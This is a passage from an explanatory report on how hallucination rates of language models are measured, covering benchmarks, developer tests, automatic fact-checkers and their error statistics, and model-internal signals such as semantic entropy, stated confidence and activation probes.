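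Search mainly prevented invented sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. GPT cited research papers more often and Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, which probably explains part of the difference between them, because a model can get a lower rate by citing sources that are easier to use, even if it represents them no more accurately.

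The hallucination rate also depends on the turn in the conversation. When models had to cite sources, the rate rose in later turns, partly because the models built on their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell in later turns because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. A test that stopped after the first reply would miss both trends.

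Grounded tests produce far lower numbers. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-based AI tools, runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported information when they summarise a document. It has tracked these rates since 2023 with its own detector, HHEM, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* by Tamber, Bao and colleagues. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports rates of 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for GPT-4. Because the leading models' scores were so close, Vectara later replaced the documents and the evaluation method.

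A model that summarises a document does not need to know any facts, because the document supplies them. GPT-5 can therefore do well on Vectara's summarisation test and badly on AA-Omniscience. Fan and colleagues also object that grounded tests such as Vectara's are closely tied to instruction-following. A model that adds a true fact from memory to a summary has broken the rule to use only the document, but this is weak evidence of how readily it makes things up. The objection matters less to a business that needs summaries to contain only what is in its documents.

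### Developers' tests on real conversations

Developers can test models on the kinds of requests that users send. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 using ChatGPT traffic, with browsing enabled, and counted errors in two ways. For GPT-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For the earlier model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The error rate therefore fell by nearly two-thirds when measured per claim and by more than three-quarters when measured per response.

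Counting only major errors greatly lowers the share of responses reported as wrong. GPT-5-thinking's responses contained about 7.5 claims on average. If each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. The published rate of responses with a major error is only 4.8%, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses. Readers can't tell from either the 4.5% or the 4.8% figure how often a response contains any error.

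These figures are hard to compare across releases. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2 (the developer's report on its tests of the new model) gave GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. That is about a quarter of the earlier rate for claims and one and a half times the earlier rate for responses. Different prompts, longer answers or a new way of dividing answers into claims could each produce such a shift. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI says in its system cards that figures for older models may come from later versions.

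OpenAI tests its newest models on a deliberately harder sample. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects the absolute rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use and warns against reading them as production rates.

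This sample of conversations that users complained about can show whether known mistakes persist, but it can exaggerate progress. The complaints reflect the misconceptions of earlier models, so a new model with just as many misconceptions, but different ones, would do better on those conversations and no better elsewhere.

Press reports of these numbers can easily omit the warning. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors on OpenAI's internal tests from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort. Blake calls 16.7% "the floor, not the ceiling" for what businesses will encounter, but does not name the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, again includes a test on cases flagged by users. If the 16.7% comes from that test, most businesses should encounter a lower error rate,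 not a higher one as Blake claims.

Published rates for GPT-5 vary widely across these designs. The model's version and settings differ slightly between rows, but far too little to explain the range.

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, no search | wrong claims in long answers on well-documented topics | about 1% | Fan and colleagues |
| Vectara's original leaderboard | summaries with unsupported content | 1.4% | TechRadar |
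| ChatGPT traffic, with search | wrong claims | 4.5% | OpenAI |
| HalluHard, no search | mostly claims with a missing or unsupportive source | 64.8% | Fan and colleagues |
| AA-Omniscience, no search | wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% | Jackson and colleagues |

### Why benchmark rates don't carry over to ordinary use

Benchmark rates are hard to convert into rates for real use, mainly because benchmark designers choose hard questions. They do this because a test that every model passes can't show which is better, but the resulting rate describes only the hard questions. GPT-5 answered about 49% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. If 5% of the questions users asked a chatbot were as hard as these, and it answered 49% of those and 1% of the rest wrongly, it would be wrong 3.4% of the time overall. To calculate the real rate this way, a developer would need to know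 how often users ask questions of each level of difficulty, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

Subject matter also affects the result. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, and different models led in law, business and health. The questions are all in English and rely heavily on sources from English-speaking countries. A hospital in Brazil could therefore learn little from the overall ranking about which model to use.

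In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short, obscure questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but little-known ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the real ones. They suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has some, so a guess has a chance of being right. A benchmark of invented names would therefore make models look more cautious than they are about obscure real facts, which users are more likely to ask about.

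Contamination can distort rates in the other direction. If a benchmark's questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model can memorise them, and its score no longer predicts how it will do on other questions. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of its original questions for this reason. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions and found that they were on average 0.2 points lower on the public ones. Memorising the public questions would have raised those scores, so there is no sign of a widespread effect. The comparison could not detect a leak of both sets.

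Hallucination rates also depend on how the prompt is worded. AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which few users do, so its rates may be lower than if the same questions were asked plainly. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage in which a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. HalluHard requires citations, which may raise its rates, because the requirement pushes models to make specific claims that a judge can check and reject.

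Reasoning effort, which sets how much a model writes to itself before answering, has a less regular effect. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. Fan and colleagues note that models that reason more tend to write longer, more detailed answers, which gives them more chances to be wrong. The effort setting can also change how much better one model appears than another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was greatest at very low reasoning settings.

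Search can change the result more than any of these settings. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly when it can search the web, which is close to the highest possible score because a few of the questions are faulty. A developer could switch on search and report that hallucination on SimpleQA had almost disappeared, even though the model was no better at recognising what it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience tests that ability more directly because it does not allow search, but its rates don't describe a chatbot that can search.

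## How reliably can an outside checker tell that an answer is hallucinated?

Most of the published rates above depend on an automatic checker, usually a second language model. It can use the text and any evidence it finds, but not the signals inside the model that wrote the text. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the better checkers matched human verdicts on 84% to 89% of single claims taken from longer answers. They do worse on answers drawn from long documents. An error rate above 10% makes it hard to measure a model's hallucination rate when only a few percent of its answers contain hallucinations.

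### Checking one paragraph

Suppose a model writes: "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born in 1952. He appeared in *The Devil's Advocate*. Taylor Hackford directed the film. Flaherty brought a rare warmth to every role." A checker splits this into claims, decides which ones need checking, looks for evidence, and judges whether the evidence supports each claim.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the method of checking an answer one fact at a time. It splits biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A response's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and responses that abstain don't count. ChatGPT scored 58% when people did the checking. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an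 automatic version.

Splitting a text into claims can change its meaning. The third sentence about Flaherty becomes the claim "Taylor Hackford directed the film", which nobody can check without knowing which film. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of FActScore. The splitter is usually a language model too, so it may replace 1952 with the actor's real birth year. The checker would then approve a claim that isn't in the text, a risk that *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), FActScore-style splitting also weakens hedges and attributions, so a guess that the model had marked as a guess can become an unhedged false claim.

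Splitting a simple text into claims seems to rarely distort it outright. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check in which two of its authors read 410 claims split from biographies and from answers about science and geography. One claim misstated the response, and 13 made no sense without their context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested splitters on more varied material, 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Between 89% and 99% of the claims followed from the original text, depending on the splitter.

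Metropolitansky and Larson found much larger differences in which claims the splitters selected. A checker should skip opinions, such as the remark about Flaherty's warmth. The splitter in SAFE, a checker from 2024, produced claims from over 90% of the sentences in which human annotators saw nothing to check. VeriScore, another 2024 checker, extracts only verifiable claims, but it missed 44% of the verifiable details. Claimify, their own splitter, missed 12%. Claimify also drops any sentence whose meaning it can't determine. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" doesn't make clear whether both companies did both things. If a dropped sentence contains a hallucination, the checker can't detect it.

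Missing context can reverse a checker's verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example in which John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulation. If the splitter writes only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulation of healthcare, leading the checker to reject a true sentence. They compared each claim with a version that included as much context as possible. With evidence from Google, the two versions received different verdicts in 11.5% to 13% of cases, and Claimify did best by a small margin.

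The next step is to find evidence. FActScore looks at a single Wikipedia page, and Flaherty's page doesn't say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page does, but FActScore doesn't check it, so it marks a true claim as unsupported. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone and then runs five Google searches on it. Zhao and colleagues found that this took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response. Their replacement, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, which took 7 minutes and cost $0.07. More recent designs try to reduce the work further. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which skips the search when the checker's confidence is already high, and *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group related claims and reuse evidence between them.

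A factuality score can depend more on the evidence used for checking than on the model being tested. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored biographies with VeriScore, which uses web search, and then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed.

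Finally, the checker has to judge each claim, and it can reach a correct verdict using the wrong evidence. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a splitter shortens a sentence about Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could confirm this with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

A text can also mislead when every claim in it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes to suggest a different story. In one original summary, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she then goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. FActScore told true summaries from altered ones no better than chance. GPT-4o mini, the model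 FActScore relied on, did somewhat better when it read the whole text at once, ranking the true version higher in 64% of comparisons.

### How often checkers agree with people

People almost always agree when they grade short answers. In *SAGE* (2025), annotators grading answers to questions from two standard sets agreed 97% to 98% of the time. People agree less often about claims from longer texts, and there the best automatic checkers agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other.

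| Comparison | Material | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with each other | short answers | 97–98% | *SAGE* |
| People with each other | biographies, checked against Wikipedia | 88–96% | Min and colleagues |
| BAFE with a majority of three people | biographies, checked against the whole web | 89% | Zhao and colleagues |
| SAFE with the same people | the same | 84% | Zhao and colleagues |
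| FActScore with the same people | the same | 70% | Zhao and colleagues |
| VeriScore with the consensus of two people | claims from long answers | 84% | Amatya and colleagues |
| The same two people with each other | the same | 78% | Amatya and colleagues |

FActScore's 70% is compatible with the error rate of under 2% that Min and colleagues report for their automatic version. Their figure is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole model, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 facts are supported, and a checker wrongly rejects 15 of these and wrongly accepts 15 of the others. Its overall score is still correct, at 60%, although 30 of its verdicts are wrong. Such a checker is good enough to rank models, but not to decide whether a particular claim deserves a reward.

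VeriScore's errors are mostly rejections of claims that have support. On the claims where both people in the audit agreed, 97% of its acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If VeriScore rejected 40% of a model's claims and these shares held, only about 28% of the model's claims would lack support. Some of those could still be true, because the audit counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence didn't settle it. VeriScore's results also vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

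A judging model without evidence is even less reliable, particularly when it grades its own answers. In the *SAGE* tests, GPT-3.5 rated 81% of its own answers to one set of questions as correct. When given search results, it rated 64% as correct, which was close to its score against the answer key.

### How flawed test labels flatter detectors

To measure a detector, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that they treat as the truth. The usual summary is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated:

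F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIVIA+, a test set built from answers that three models were meant to base on source texts of up to 94,000 characters. People also find long sources hard to check. A single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels for each sentence. They also made a second set of labels by asking a language model whether each answer fitted its source.

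| Detector | F1, sources under 1,000 characters | F1, sources over 5,000 characters | F1 overall, human labels | F1 overall, labels from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model | 0.725 | 0.504 | 0.663 | 0.708 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 0.739 | 0.508 | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Judging model shown three examples | 0.711 | 0.594 | 0.692 | 0.929 |
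| Judging model with an optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.535 | 0.670 | 0.912 |

Every detector did much worse on long sources. The fine-tuned detector's score fell from 0.725 to 0.504. A plain judging model given no examples dropped least, from 0.712 to 0.621. The detectors used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better on long sources.

The last column shows that labels from a language model can make a checker look more accurate than it is. The judging model with three examples agreed with 93% of these labels but only 74% of the human labels. The language model's labels were themselves only 74.9% accurate. The plain judging model had the same accuracy, and Chen and colleagues left it out of this comparison, presumably because it had produced the labels. The high scores therefore mostly show that one model makes the same mistakes when given slightly different prompts. By contrast,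 when Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the F1 score of the judging model with three examples fell from 0.692 to 0.613.

Artificial hallucinations also make detectors look better than they are. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval, a test set for which researchers told a model to write wrong answers, but about 0.67 on TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth, which contain naturally occurring errors. A developer who tests a detector on artificial errors could conclude that the problem is almost solved.

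Human labels can also be faulty. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had people re-examine the 344 that looked most doubtful. They concluded that 6.7% of all the examples had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. The right label for one example depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, dropped from second to fifth among nine.

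Monperrus (2026) avoided most of these problems by checking claims about himself. For *MonperrusBench*, he asked 29 models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, and marked the false statements. He then gave five judging models each biography and a list of every falsehood he had found. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.93, although it had made four false statements in its own biography of him. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.29. The test is small, with one person and one prompt. Because the judges were given the list, it also measures only how well they recognise falsehoods that someone has already found.

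### From a flag rate to a hallucination rate

The share of answers that a detector flags is not the hallucination rate, because the detector misses some hallucinations and flags some correct answers. Let h be the true rate, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. Then

flag rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

and solving for h gives

h = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judging models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it works only if the detector does better than guessing, meaning that s is greater than f.

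If a detector catches 90% of hallucinations (s = 0.9), wrongly flags 5% of correct answers (f = 0.05), and flags 8% of all answers, the true hallucination rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. In 1,000 answers there are about 35 hallucinations, of which the detector catches 32, and 965 correct answers, of which it flags 48. Most flags are therefore false alarms, so penalizing every flagged answer in training would penalize more correct answers than hallucinated ones. With this detector, the flag rate overstates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below one in three and understates it when the true rate is higher.

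The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of f. Suppose the developer estimated f by running the detector on 400 answers that people had confirmed as correct, and it flagged 20 of them. The 95% confidence interval for f then runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%, and the corrected hallucination rate could be from about 1% to 6%. Running the detector on a million more unchecked answers wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the 400 confirmed answers.

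To estimate the hallucination rate to within half a percentage point, the developer would need about 9,400 confirmed correct answers, even if they knew s and the flag rate exactly. Hand-labelling about 5,200 ordinary answers would give the same precision without a detector. At low hallucination rates, an automatic detector saves labour only if the developer can reuse the estimate of f many times.

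Reusing one model's f for another is risky because f, the share of correct answers that the detector wrongly flags, can differ between models. Suppose two models both hallucinate 3.5% of the time, but the second states more obscure facts, so its f is 7% instead of 5%. If the developer applies the first model's f to both, the second model's corrected rate is 5.8% instead of 3.5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences in practice. For one judge on biology questions, s − f was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the flag rate by about eleven. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same correction to the two models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

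The developer also has to measure s and f on answers like those people actually see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about harmful posts online, warns that error rates from a convenient sample may not apply to what people actually see. The plain judging model on TRIVIA+ had a sensitivity of 0.82, and its published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.29. If that false-alarm rate carried over to a model that never hallucinated, the judge would still flag about 29% of its answers.

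A judge with low sensitivity can make hallucination look rarer than it is. If a judge catches one hallucination in five and never raises a false alarm, a flag rate of 1% means a true rate of 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

### How many answers a rare hallucination requires

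A developer who wants to catch rare hallucinations needs a large sample even with a perfect detector. If a hallucination occurs once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing none in n answers is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

so the developer needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A test of 300 answers would miss it 74% of the time.

Seeing a hallucination is also much easier than measuring its rate. If 3,000 answers contain three hallucinations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.29%. A detector with a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05 would raise about 150 false alarms in those answers, and someone would have to check everything it flagged to find the three real cases. These calculations assume that the answers are independent, and 3,000 variations on one question would provide much less information.

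### Facts that no checker can settle

Some facts are unpublished, so an outside checker can't look them up. Grok 4 listed photography among Monperrus's interests, and he could reject this only because he knows his own hobbies. Min and colleagues found a similar case when a search-based chatbot wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. His Wikipedia page doesn't mention any donations, so the claim counted as unsupported, although the omission is weak evidence that he never made any. In a sample of 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, the only evidence against 23% of them was that a page didn't mention them. The TRIVIA+ annotators used separate labels for claims that the source contradicted and claims that it didn't mention, which lets a developer see how many of the supposed hallucinations are merely unconfirmed.

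A medical answer can depend on facts that nobody has recorded yet. In one test question, Norman and colleagues describe joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers, and ask whether the patient has psoriatic arthritis. A doctor would examine the patient and might order tests. A checker can establish that the symptoms fit the disease, but not whether this person has it, so it can only judge whether the answer was too confident.

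Sources can also contradict each other. FActScore assumes that its source contains no conflicts, but Min and colleagues found one in the Wikipedia article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala. The article's text mentions "various" awards for his first film as a director, while a table lists only one. A checker's verdict would depend on which passage it retrieved. More searching can't settle a question on which good sources disagree, and Min and colleagues say their method isn't suitable for debatable claims.

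An outside checker needs dated sources for facts that can change. Norman and colleagues asked a political consultant to help write questions such as whether someone can register to vote in California on election day. States can change their voting rules, so a checker that retrieves last year's page may approve an outdated answer and reject a current one.

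## Can a model's own signals show when it is making something up?

A model's own signals can often show when it is making something up, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked the same question again. A developer can measure this variation without searching for evidence on every claim. But a model that has learned something false can repeat it as consistently as a true fact, and most of these signals then don't reveal the error.

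### Token probabilities and repeated answers

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one the model writes is probably wrong.

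To score a sentence of J tokens with probabilities p₁ … p_J, they use either the average or the maximum of −ln p:

average = −(1/J) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_J)

maximum = the largest value of −ln pⱼ

A token with a probability of 0.9 has a negative log probability of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a negative log probability of 3.0. The maximum over a sentence can therefore pick out one improbable date in otherwise routine text. A related measure, entropy, uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at a given point. It is zero if one token is certain and highest if all are equally likely.

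Companies don't always release these probabilities, so Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to work from text alone. It generates 20 more responses to the same request and compares each sentence of the original response with them. In one version, a language model judges whether each new response supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 3 of the 20 responses support a sentence and 17 don't, it scores 0.85 and is probably hallucinated.

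In 238 encyclopaedia-style passages written by GPT-3, SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences better than token probabilities did. However, 73% of the sentences were at least partly inaccurate, so even random flags would have been right 73% of the time.

### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities can also mislead because one answer can be worded in many ways. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which makes it look less certain than it is. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning.

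They sample several answers to a question, usually ten, and have a language model group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates P(c) from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group and works about as well.

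For example, suppose a model answers "What is the target of Sotorasib?" ten times. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C.

| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) × ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (correct) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all meant different things. Entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30 if the model phrased every answer differently, even if they all named KRAS G12C.

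Researchers usually evaluate such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790, while entropy based on wording scored 0.691.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a model sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a hallucination. For long answers such as biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This takes far more computation than reading token probabilities.

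### The probability of an error

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers, not the chance that an answer is wrong. If the model in the example had answered KRAS G12D six times and KRAS G12C three times, the entropy would still be 0.90, but the share of wrong answers would rise from 40% to 70%. A developer deciding whether a model should answer a question or abstain needs to know the probability that it will get that question wrong.

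Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, define this probability for a prompt x as

p*(x) = Σ p(a | x) × wrong(a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers a, and wrong(a) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Earlier detectors that predict errors before the model answers usually learned from one label per question, which recorded whether the model's most likely answer was wrong. Suppose the most likely answer is correct but has a probability of only 20%, and the other 80% is spread over many wrong answers. The label marks the question as safe, although p* is 0.8. The reverse can happen when a correct answer has many wordings and a wrong answer has only one.

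Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore sample ten answers to each question and train the detector to predict the share that are wrong. They prove that this share is an unbiased estimate of p* and that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has a lower variance. The estimate is still rough for any single question, with a standard error of about 0.14 if p* is 0.3. Training on many questions averages out much of this noise, but not grading mistakes. If the automatic grader consistently rejects a correct wording, the detector will learn to treat questions with that answer as risky.

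### Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest way to estimate the chance of an error is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models their own answers, asked whether each was true, and used the probability a model gave to "True" as its confidence. Larger models were better at judging their answers, and their probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions worked on questions like those in training but were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

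Later tests were less favourable. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, asking a model whether an answer was true had an AUROC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, although the method seemed to work better with larger models.

Users of a chatbot usually see only the confidence it states in words or numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, prompts a model to rate how likely its answer is to be correct by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what such ratings measure. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about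 this choice when it gave the rating.

Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across eight models, four of which reason before answering. In the other four, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions, which made its stated confidence useless on that set.

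The gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right, because a model that commits whenever its confidence exceeds some cutoff will make choices that its confidence predicts very well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that is separate from the evidence for it.

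This test relies on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence, which is doubtful for reasoning models. Their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, and by the time they write the final answer, its probability is often close to 1. In four of seven comparisons on these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. Stated confidence may be the best signal available to someone who can't see inside a reasoning model, but a rating of 90% shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of being right. Training that scores stated confidence against whether the answer was correct could bring the ratings closer to the actual chance of being right.

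### Reading the model's activations

A developer with access to the model can also use its activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind calculates

probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for a token at one layer, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

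A probe can run before the model has written anything, so the model can still search the web or abstain. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained probes on the activations for the question alone, using five models with up to 9 billion parameters and three question sets. Their best probe learned which words of the question to weight most and was trained on the share of wrong answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, while asking the models for their confidence before they answered gave 0.48 to 0.61. Compared with a simple probe, weighting the words raised the AUROC by 0.09 on average, and training on the share of wrong answers instead of a single label added about 0.03.

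Kumaran found much less information about correctness before the model answered. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple probe at the end of a multiple-choice question predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53. Just after the answer, the AUROC was 0.66, while another probe at the same point predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also found that their more elaborate probe had no advantage on multiple-choice questions, so how well errors can be predicted in advance probably depends on the type of question.

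In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers while the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each name, date and citation in the training answers as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens, so a phrase such as "born in 2002" can score high even if only the last digits are wrong.

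They also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, but a KL anchor kept the change very small with little loss of accuracy. The AUROC figures for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
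| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These are large improvements, and a simple probe adds almost no computation. That also makes probes attractive as a source of reward in training. But probes still make too many mistakes for most uses. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated items in long factual answers. In an answer with 95 real names and dates and 5 invented ones, it would catch about 4 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the real ones.

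The labels were also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A probe trained on such labels can learn the labeller's mistakes, and a test that uses the same labeller won't reveal them.

The team then used the LoRA probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B and make it abstain whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical.

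### Whether probes work on new subjects and models

Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe did worse than semantic entropy (0.687 against 0.790), and even worse on question sets it hadn't been trained on. But they trained it on only 400 questions, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers. More data may explain much of the difference, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on new kinds of question.

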